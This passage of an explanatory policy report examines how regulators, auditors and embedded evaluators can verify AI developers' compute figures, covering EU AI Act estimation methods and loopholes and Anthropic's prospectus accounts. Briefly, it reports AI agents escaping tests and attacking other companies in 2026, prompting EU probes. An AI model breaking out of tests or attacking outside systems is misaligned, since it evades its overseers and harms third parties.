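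In October the group followed this with a proposal to make firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported that the proposal would give the federal government more information about AI's role in that work. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

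A disclosure of this kind would involve compute totals only if developers had to report AI's role in terms of compute. A developer could instead report the share of code that AI writes or the share of experiments it runs. If AI agents used 30 million of a company's 100 million research chip-hours, and the company used 400 million chip-hours altogether, the agents' share would be 30% of research compute but 7.5% of total compute. Officials would need to specify which share they wanted.

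There are good reasons to keep such figures confidential. The Commerce Department called the information it sought in 2024 "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. A list of the country's largest clusters, with their locations and capacities, would help a foreign intelligence service or a saboteur. Developers are also likely to answer more fully if their competitors will never see the answers, and officials can ask for project-level detail that no company would agree to publish.

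Far fewer people can spot a mistake in a confidential report than in a published one. If a developer publishes a false chip count, its suppliers, former employees and analysts at groups such as Epoch may notice that it doesn't fit what they know. Only a few officials see a figure sent to the Commerce Department in confidence, and they may have neither the time nor the expertise to check it. Confidential reports are therefore more valuable when the officials who receive them must test them, but none of these schemes clearly requires officials to test a compute figure.

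### A secret standard

The 2023 scheme kept companies' answers secret but published the thresholds and the questions. The Trump administration's scheme for reviewing AI models keeps the standard secret as well.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their most advanced models to the government voluntarily, up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the order also directed the Treasury, defence and homeland security secretaries to develop a classified process for deciding which models to cover and assessing them. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the White House shared a draft framework with the leading developers in July, but there was no public draft by the end of the month. Semafor reported that the White House then said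 it did not plan to release the details.

Public accounts of the framework describe tests of cybersecurity risk, and there is no indication that it asks for compute or staffing totals. Outsiders can't rule this out, however, because the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it and whether developers could still share their models with other governments. He called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although developers take part voluntarily.

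In *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, Gold (2026) reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the framework. Their objection to secrecy is understandable, because regulators do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test the safety of cars. If officials announced that a model had passed a secret test, nobody outside could tell whether the test was demanding.

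A Semafor columnist defended the secrecy, partly by arguing that there is not yet much to hide. He said nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and compared AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and research to become safe. In his view, the framework's real use is to give the government a head start in understanding new models, including their cyberattack capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

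It is reasonable to withhold the tests themselves, because developers could train their models to pass a published test, and an adversary could learn from it which attacks worry the government most. The White House could still publish which models the framework covers, who carries out the tests and what happens when a model fails, without revealing any test questions or company results.

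## Training compute figures filed with the European Commission

European Union (EU) law goes further than the American laws. A developer that trains a large enough model for the European market must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, how much compute the training takes. The developer calculates the figure itself, and there is no public evidence that the Commission has ever checked one.

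### What developers report and who can read it

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for developers of "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 US order, the Act presumes that the model is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", which roughly means it could cause large-scale harm. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

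The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Under the guidelines, the notification should give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describe how the developer estimated it. Developers set aside chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to make the estimate before the main training run begins. The number in a notification may therefore be based on planned training. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must track its compute and notify the Commission if the total later passes the threshold.

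Developers must also keep technical documentation covering the compute and energy they used, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for complying with the AI Act, includes a form with entries for both. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can see the entries on request, and national authorities can ask it to obtain them. Companies that build products on the model receive separate documentation, and the FAQ's list of what that documentation should contain does not include compute or energy. The public gets a summary of the content used for training, but no compute figure.

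The Commission says that, under Article 78 of the Act, it will protect trade secrets, confidential business information and public security when it handles data from its supervision and investigations. As in the American scheme, rivals and outside analysts cannot read the figures.

The duties apply to models that a developer places on the EU market. According to the FAQ, they also apply to a model used internally if that use is essential for providing a product to others or affects people's rights. A model that only helps a developer's own researchers might never appear in a filing, even if its training took far more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

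### Two ways to calculate the figure

Developers can estimate training compute from the hardware they used or from the design of the model. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they ran in seconds (L), their peak speed in FLOP per second (H) and their utilisation (U), which is the share of peak speed they actually achieved:

C = N × L × H × U

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the same as an H100 in 16-bit format, and averages 40% of that speed. The training compute is 20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

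The second method uses the number of parameters (P), another name for the model's weights, and the number of tokens (D), the fragments of text it learns from:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Multiplying by the parameter and adding the result takes two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. If the model in the example has 500 billion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, the estimated training compute is 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

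The guidelines give this formula only for some "dense" language models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models are divided into parts and use only a few at a time. If the example model used 50 billion of its 500 billion parameters on each token, training would take about 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the threshold. The Commission would therefore need to know how the model is built before it could use the formula.

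The two estimates for the dense model differ by less than 4%. Their agreement is useful evidence because they should come from different records, the data centre's logs for the chips and running time and the training team's files for the parameters and tokens. If the developer had accidentally left out half the chips, the hardware estimate would be about half the other one. Small gaps can have innocent causes, such as calculations that chips repeat to save memory.

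Agreement between the two estimates is much weaker evidence when the developer supplies every input. Utilisation is the easiest input to adjust, and setting it to 38.6% would make the estimates match exactly. Engineers often calculate utilisation by dividing the operations the model needed by the number the chips could have performed. If the developer does this, the hardware method gives the same answer as the other formula by construction, so the agreement proves nothing.

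The Commission's own worked examples also rely on guesses about utilisation. For one unnamed model, it took 370,000 H100 chip-hours from the developer's published description and assumed 50% utilisation, which gave about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40%, the estimate would have been about 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

A dishonest developer could make two false estimates agree. If it claimed that the example model's chips ran for 11.6 days and that the model trained on 2.7 trillion tokens, both formulas would give 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The cloud company's invoices would reveal the false claim, because they would show about 43 million chip-hours instead of the 5.6 million implied by the developer's figures.

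Electricity records could also help. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the real run used about 60 gigawatt-hours and the invented one would have used about 8. But the developer also reports the energy figure, so it could change that to match the invented run. The Commission would have to compare the figure with a bill from the electricity supplier or, for a site in Europe, with the energy data that data centres report separately. The public sees that data only as pooled statistics.

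### The 30% margin

Developers may use any method to estimate training compute, provided that, in their own "best judgement", the true figure is within 30% of the one they report. They are expected to record their assumptions and how uncertain they are. A developer that reports 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP can therefore comply if the true figure is anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁵, so the second significant figure means little.

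The margin makes no difference to whether the strictest duties apply to most of the largest models. If a developer reports 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be as low as 4.3 × 10²⁵, which is well over the threshold. But if the estimate is 8 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵. At the top of that range, the model is over the threshold even though the developer followed the guidelines and had no reason to notify anyone. The same could happen with any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and the threshold.

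The Commission is also unlikely to see these estimates. A developer that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ sends no notification, so the AI Office would see the figure only if it requested the technical documentation. If the model is free and open-source, the developer may not have to keep that documentation.

Some margin is reasonable before training, when nobody knows exactly how long a run will last or how often chips will fail. Afterwards the developer has logs and should be able to report compute more precisely. With a 10% margin on the final figure, a model reported at 8 × 10²⁴ could not be over the threshold, because the true figure could be no higher than 8.8 × 10²⁴.

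The words "best judgement" may matter more than the percentage margin. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its number format. Suppose a developer trains on H100s in 8-bit format and measures utilisation against the 8-bit peak, but uses the 16-bit peak, which is half as high, in the formula. The developer would then estimate a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 8 × 10²⁴. This error is far outside the margin, but the developer could say it honestly believed its estimate. The guidelines are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

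The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A low compute estimate would therefore not protect a developer from designation if its model was obviously as capable as its rivals' best.

### Which compute counts

Two honest developers could apply both formulas correctly and still report very different totals, because they disagree about what counts as part of a model's training. Under the guidelines, a developer should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions. Casper and colleagues had already criticised some of these exceptions when they appeared in guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

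| Compute used for | Commission's guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private training data, including rejected samples | Count | Count |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Leave out | Count, unless it is someone else's free, open model |
| Training someone else's free, open model that the developer builds on | Count | Leave out |
| Failed experiments | Leave out if people only learned lessons from them | Count if they were part of developing the model |
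| Testing | Leave out if purely diagnostic | Leave out if done only to reduce risks to society |

The guidelines are laxer about distillation. A developer could use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a teacher model that it never releases, then use the teacher's outputs to train a much smaller model for sale. The developer would count the compute used to generate those outputs, but not the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The guidelines are stricter about reused models. If a company starts from another developer's open model, trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and adds 4 × 10²⁴ of its own, the guidelines give a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. Casper and colleagues would count only the 4 × 10²⁴. They argue that it is often impossible to find out how much compute went into an open model, and that anyone can already use it for free. They would make an exception for a model that the same developer had released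 recently, such as in the previous six months. Without this exception, a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and leave out the compute it had already used.

The guidelines have a similar loophole for synthetic data, which is training data that another model generates. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. But it does not have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other material on the internet.

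Generating synthetic data can take far more compute than training on it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 500 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate 20 trillion tokens. Suppose its developer keeps the best 2 trillion and uses them to train a model with 70 billion parameters. Training takes only 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, but the total is about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer has to notify the Commission. If it put all 20 trillion tokens online, it could argue that the total was 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Few developers would give their rivals such a valuable dataset just to avoid notifying the Commission, but one that planned to release the data anyway would benefit from the exception.

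The rule on failed experiments is easier to exploit. Developers can leave out failed attempts to generate synthetic data if they discard the results. A developer that generates ten equal batches and uses one could count all ten by describing them as a single selection process, or count only one by describing the other nine as failures. The reported compute for the data would differ by a factor of ten, even though the data and the model would be the same.

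Casper and colleagues propose written justifications as part of an itemised report, which would show this sort of choice. The Commission asks for a total and a description of the method, and that description may not be detailed enough to show how a developer classified those nine batches.

They also recommend separate thresholds for compute and cost. Data written by people is expensive but uses almost no compute, and synthetic data is the reverse, so a developer could stay under either threshold by changing the mix. A cost figure would also help check the compute figure. At the $1.95 an hour that Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic in 2024, the 43 million chip-hours in the earlier example would cost about $84 million. If the developer reported spending $10 million, the Commission would have reason to ask about the difference.

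Even an accurate filing would leave out much of a developer's compute. If the company in the example has 100,000 chips, the training run uses only a fifth of its chip-hours for the quarter, and the filing would not cover the other four-fifths. Neither the notification nor the list of required documentation includes the number of staff.

### Powers to check, and how the Commission has used them

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information under Article 91, conduct its own evaluation of a model under Article 92, and order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model under Article 93. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

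Article 91 is the most useful of these for checking compute. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal commentary, explains that the Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any further information needed to show that it is complying. This covers the compute entry and probably also the logs and invoices behind it. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request or gives an incomplete or misleading answer. But it would normally receive the cloud company's invoices through the developer it was checking, so it would have to confirm that they were genuine and that none were missing.

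An evaluation would help less. Since 10 August, detailed rules have governed how developers give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. An evaluator with access to the weights could count the parameters, one of the inputs to the second formula, but could not get the number of training tokens from the finished model in the same way. If the model performed much better than others trained with similar compute, the developer might have understated the total, but it might also have found a better training method or learned from a stronger model.

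The Commission's powers over models do not appear to include searching a data centre. Mondaq describes inspections of premises and interviews only for certain AI systems, meaning finished products. These include products made by the same company as the underlying model. Officials inspecting a chatbot might find training records for the model behind it, but it is not clear that they could carry out an inspection to look for those records.

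The European Commission says the AI Office had been receiving information from developers and discussing compliance with them since 2025. The office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, to more than 30 companies. Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) that the requests concerned safety, security and "how they train their models". That phrase could include compute, but it probably refers to training data. A Commission spokesman quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) said the two main subjects were safety and security, and copyright. According to Mondaq, the safety questions covered outside evaluators and monitoring of models after release.

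The Commission has not published the requests, so one of them may have asked for a compute figure, though no public account mentions it. If none did, that would be understandable, because models were breaking out of tests and attacking other companies that summer, which was more urgent than an error in a FLOP estimate.

In November the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic a further, narrower round of questions about those incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that officials were planning formal proceedings against both companies, which might not begin until January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

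The AI Office has few people to check these figures. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 people work on AI safety, and they also have to assess the companies' safety measures and incident reports. The Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These tests should make the Commission less dependent on what developers say about a model's behaviour, but will not show how many chips trained the model.

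Incident reports have already shown how hard it is to establish that a developer has declared everything. Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that the Commission lacked an overall picture, had learned of some cases from the press, and was now asking how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission would probably have to look for an understated compute total itself, because there would be no victim to tell a journalist about it, as there is when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems.

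## Anthropic's share-sale filing and what audited accounts reveal about compute

The European Commission would normally see a cloud company's invoices only if the developer handed them over. A company that sells shares to the American public has to show its invoices to an outside auditor and publish its accounts. Anthropic did so in autumn 2026, and its accounts are the best public evidence so far of what a leading developer spends on compute. But they list spending in dollars rather than numbers of chips, and in categories designed for investors.

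### The compute bill

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus as part of a Form S-1, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before its first public share sale. It had spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* divided the bill as follows:

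| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share of 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 100% |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 66% |

Only the first two rows are Anthropic's own figures. Tom's Hardware calculated the $5.93 billion in the last row by subtracting the cost of serving customers and its estimate of the most that free access could have cost. The result is a journalist's estimate, though probably a fairly good one.

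Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the filing on 2 November. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the company's compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of the year rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%. That implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion, with about $9.8 billion of it in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year.

Anthropic did not disclose how many chips it uses, how its fleet divides between Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, or how many gigawatts they draw. It called its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" but did not explain how it divides the cost among them, Tom's Hardware notes.

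The missing rule could make a large difference. For example, Anthropic might reserve 30% of its chips for customers, who keep them busy half the time, and let researchers use them for the other half. Customers would then account for 30% of the bill, or $2.7 billion, if Anthropic divided costs by reservation, but only 15%, or $1.3 billion, if it divided them by use. Both methods would be defensible and would give the same total.

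Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to page 228 of the filing, cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Headcount had grown by about 170% in a year, which implies roughly 2,000 employees a year earlier. Published accounts of the filing do not break headcount down by function, so they do not show how many people work on safety. Dividing $35 billion of revenue over 12 months by 5,300 employees gives the $6.6 million per employee that Anthropic reported. Because Anthropic supplied all three numbers, this confirms only that its arithmetic is consistent and does not verify the headcount against payroll records.

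Anthropic was more open about its future spending. Its signed purchase contracts and leases, almost entirely for computing, came to about $895 billion, of which it must pay $69.8 billion within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The amount due within a year is about 1.8 times its third-quarter rate of spending. Rivals can now see roughly how fast Anthropic plans to grow.

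### A draft that the regulator read first

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft of the filing to the SEC, months before the public version appeared. The submission would let Anthropic go public once the SEC had finished its review. In such a review, SEC staff send the company written comments and the company revises its draft. The company must normally publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. Anthropic set its price range on 10 November, 15 days after publication.

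Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* described the confidential draft prospectus's figures for 2025 about four weeks before the public filing. The filing later confirmed several earlier Reuters exclusives, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

A company can also submit a draft and never publish it. OpenAI filed confidentially too, but its chief executive then said it would not sell shares in 2026. SEC staff may therefore hold recent OpenAI accounts that the public cannot read. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron. The Financial Times verified them, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors.

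The SEC normally publishes its comments and the company's replies some weeks after the review ends. Outsiders can then see which figures the staff questioned and how the company responded. The Commerce Department's 2024 survey had no equivalent. A compute regulator could copy the SEC by later publishing its questions, redacted to keep the figures secret.

SEC staff check the document for missing or contradictory information, but their review is not an audit, and they do not visit data centres or ask Amazon for its bills. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, and that telling investors otherwise is a crime.

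### What an auditor tests

US rules require a prospectus to contain audited annual accounts, but figures for the months since the last full year can be unaudited. An auditor should therefore have examined Anthropic's accounts for 2025, when its compute and infrastructure cost $7.3 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026 is an interim figure, which auditors usually only review. A review gives limited assurance because auditors question managers and look for unexpected changes but do little testing of invoices.

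Even for 2025, the auditor may not have given an opinion on the compute total. An audit opinion covers the financial statements and their notes, but not management's commentary elsewhere in a prospectus. Anthropic splits its compute costs across three lines of its accounts: cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing, so the opinion covers the total only if that figure appears in the notes.

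To test whether recorded costs are real, an auditor picks entries from Anthropic's ledger and traces each one to an invoice, the contract that set the price and the bank payment. The auditor can also write to a supplier such as Google to ask how much it billed. These checks would catch invented costs, but not a bill that Anthropic had left out of its ledger.

To look for missing bills, the auditor has to start with records outside the ledger. It can check that the ledger contains a cost for each signed contract, or check whether any payments made after the end of the year were for compute supplied before it. A supplier's statement of everything it billed is better still. These tests could find the 20,000 rented chips left out of the false declaration in the earlier example, because the cloud company would have billed for them.

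Confirmation letters from suppliers work particularly well for compute because a few suppliers account for most of the cost. OpenAI paid Microsoft close to half of its $34 billion of costs in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so a single letter from Microsoft could confirm nearly half the total. But the suppliers are not wholly independent. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares, The Tech Portal reports, and would lose money if Anthropic's accounts turned out to be false. Collusion is still unlikely, because a supplier that confirmed a false bill would probably have to falsify its own accounts too.

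Auditors also have good reason to look for missing compute. A company selling shares is tempted to leave out costs to appear more profitable, and auditors are trained to expect this. A developer that hid compute to stay below a legal limit would have to leave out the same costs. Auditors have less reason to look for overstated safety work, because a developer could relabel ordinary research as safety research without changing its total costs or profit.

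The auditor also tests whether costs are in the right category. Investors watch the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, which was 85% for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. If the company had wrongly recorded $1 billion of serving costs as R&D, the true share would be 79%, and serving would make up 38% of its compute spending instead of 27%. An auditor would care about an error of that size, but would have much less reason to care which R&D costs were for safety, because the accounts have no separate line for them.

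Auditors set a materiality threshold, the size at which an error could affect investors' decisions, and plan their tests around it rather than trying to find every error. For a loss-making company, a common rule of thumb is about 1% of revenue or costs. Anthropic's 2025 revenue and operating loss imply costs of at least $12.6 billion, so by this rule its auditor might have tolerated an error of around $126 million.

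At $2 per H100-equivalent hour, $126 million buys 63 million chip-hours. With H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, that is about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nine times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and just below the threshold in the 2023 US executive order. An accounting error of this size, though too small to matter to investors, could therefore hide a training run that is very important to regulators.

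### From dollars to chips

Epoch AI's conversion of Anthropic's 2024 spending also works for this bill. The first half of 2026 had 181 days, or 4,344 hours. Over that period, $8.95 billion would have paid for about 1.03 million H100-equivalents running continuously at $2 per H100-equivalent hour, or about 0.69 million at $3.

Both prices may be too high, because Epoch AI cites August 2025 survey prices of about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent hour for three-year rentals. The table shows how much the result depends on the price.

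| Price per H100-equivalent hour | All compute ($8.95 billion) | Serving customers ($2.38 billion) | Training, research and internal use (at least $5.93 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | 1.58 million | 0.42 million | 1.05 million |
| $1.60 | 1.29 million | 0.34 million | 0.85 million |
| $2.00 | 1.03 million | 0.27 million | 0.68 million |
| $3.00 | 0.69 million | 0.18 million | 0.46 million |

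Even if the $8.95 billion is correct to the dollar, the largest total in the table is 2.3 times the smallest. The share of compute used to serve customers depends less on the price of a chip-hour. If every chip-hour cost the same, that share would be 27% whatever the price. But if customers' requests ran mostly on cheaper chips, it would be more than 27%.

The price of compute depends partly on the chip and the length of the contract. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a recent Google TPU costs its owner 44% less per hour than a comparable Nvidia chip. Anthropic secured $5 billion of its compute through short-term deals that cost significantly more than its long-term ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, which links those deals to the third-quarter loss. If Anthropic recorded the whole $5 billion in that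 quarter, it made up about half of the quarter's $9.8 billion compute bill. If all the compute cost $2 an hour, that bill would have covered about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. If the short-term half cost $4 an hour and the rest $2, it would have covered about 1.65 million.

The bill also reflects the compute available to Anthropic rather than how much it used. The company records the expense "as compute becomes available to us", and it owes Google and Amazon minimum payments even if it leaves their chips idle. "Infrastructure" may also include data storage and other services, so some of the money may not have bought chip-hours.

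An auditor could avoid most of this guesswork. Cloud invoices often list the type of chip, the hours and the hourly rate, so an auditor who already has them could add up the hours as well as the dollars. The auditor could then convert the hours for each type of chip into H100-equivalents and confirm the total without publishing any prices. Contracts that charge for a block of capacity would take more work, but they presumably specify how much capacity the supplier must deliver.

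### Comparing the accounts with Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's computing capacity before the company published its accounts. It started from the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo to investors, which it adjusted to 1.38. It assumed that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia chips and TPUs, which provide about 977. The average is 865 per megawatt, so the estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

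The range is wide mainly because the power figure is a rival's estimate and could be from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic's undisclosed mix of chips adds less uncertainty, since raising the assumed Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowered Epoch's estimate by only 15%. As a check, Epoch looked at two Amazon data-centre campuses that Anthropic uses, which together probably gave the company 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents.

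The accounts support Epoch's figures fairly well. Epoch had relied on a press report that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and allowed for an error of about 20% either way. The filing's figure of $7.3 billion is 7% higher, but it may include infrastructure that the press figure left out. Epoch used the press figure to estimate the fleet at the end of 2024, and the higher figure would raise that estimate by only about 3%.

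Anthropic's compute spending rose quickly during 2026, so an estimate of its fleet has to be compared with spending from the same period. In the second quarter, the company earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute, on revenue of $11.56 billion, which puts its compute spending at about $5.6 billion. It spent about $3.4 billion in the first quarter. If it began the year with 1.19 million H100-equivalents, it paid about $1.32 an hour for each in that quarter, within the range of survey prices that Epoch cites.

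This agreement is useful because the evidence comes from separate sources, a rival's estimate of Anthropic's power and Anthropic's own costs. But it is loose, since the implied price would be $1.86 or $0.91 an hour at the ends of Epoch's range, and any growth in the fleet during the quarter would lower it further. The comparison does make $3 an hour look implausible, because at that price the first quarter's bill would have paid for only about 520,000 H100-equivalents, nearly all of which the two Amazon campuses could have supplied.

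Epoch has less information when a developer belongs to a larger company. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $16.76 billion in 2025 on activities listed in its accounts as "Alphabet-level activities". Most of this was probably AI research, but it also included legal costs and philanthropy. Epoch had to guess how much of Google's computing power went to Google DeepMind, and its estimate for the end of 2025 ranges from 1.01 million to 2.55 million H100-equivalents. For Meta's AI lab, Epoch assumed a share of between 33% and 80% of Meta's compute, and described the assumption as "vibe-sy".

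Suppliers' accounts can sometimes narrow these ranges. CoreWeave, a cloud company, had revenue of about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reported that only two customers accounted for more than 10% of it. Epoch believes those customers were Microsoft and OpenAI. CoreWeave did not disclose what Meta paid, but if Epoch is right, it must have been less than about $200 million that quarter, a rate of $800 million a year, even though Meta's contract was worth about $2.3 billion a year.

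### Liability for a false figure

Anthropic has much more to lose from a false figure in its prospectus than from one in a compute report to a regulator. It sold $81.3 billion of shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a material false statement or omission in the filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover up to the offering price, so in theory the claims could reach the full $81.3 billion. The EU's maximum fine for an AI developer, 3% of annual turnover, would be about $1 billion for Anthropic.

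Directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable, unless they can show they investigated properly. The auditor is liable for the annual accounts it approved, but generally not for interim figures it only reviewed. They all therefore have a reason to question the numbers before publication. As a listed company, Anthropic will also have to publish quarterly accounts and audited annual ones. The figures need not take long to prepare, since Anthropic published its third-quarter results 33 days after the quarter ended.

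This liability protects investors, and it is much weaker where they have little at stake. Buyers can recover a loss only if the share price has fallen, and the company can defend itself by showing that something other than the false statement caused the fall. If Anthropic overstated its spending on safety research by $200 million in a half-year but reported its total costs correctly, investors might not lose anything. The company also cannot be liable for misstating the proportion of its costs that goes to safety if it never states one, and no accounting rule requires it to.

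The accounts would be of little use to a government that wanted to slow AI research. If officials paid Anthropic to move $1 billion of compute from training more capable models to safety research, the R&D line would not change, because it includes both kinds of work. Anthropic could add a note to its annual accounts stating how much it spent on safety compute and how it defined the term. The auditor would then have to test that figure along with the others, though its materiality level might be well above $50 million and well below $1 billion.

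## Outside reviewers who may see what the public may not

Anthropic's financial auditor can see its cloud invoices but has little reason to ask which chips were used for safety work. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company, read some of its internal records and publish their conclusions. They could check a compute or staffing total without publishing the figure, but their agreements so far mostly concern how models behave. No public evidence shows that any outside reviewer has seen either total.

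### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the pledge in an essay calling for slower development of the most capable models. He compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, who work inside large banks and have broad access to their data and staff, according to a legal analysis by Holland & Knight. He suggested that, as a later step, companies in democratic countries might agree to limit their training compute. Evaluators already inside the companies would be obvious candidates to check compliance with those limits.

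The closest arrangement so far is between Anthropic and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

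The ban on architecture details could hinder a compute check, because one of the two usual ways to estimate training compute starts from a model's number of parameters, which Anthropic may well regard as part of the architecture. METR could still use the other method, multiplying the number of chips by their running time, if its access includes the data-centre logs.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted text. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, lists the same three excluded subjects among the permitted grounds for redaction. The list does not mention compute or staffing, so it is unclear whether Anthropic could redact those totals.

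Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish its review. Anthropic is also creating an intermediate level of access that will give evaluators more information and let them publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training. thezvi complained that evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, can talk only to certain employees, and have not been asked to check whether OpenAI keeps its own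 safety commitments. The last complaint is the most relevant here because those commitments included OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute.

### What METR saw and what it told readers

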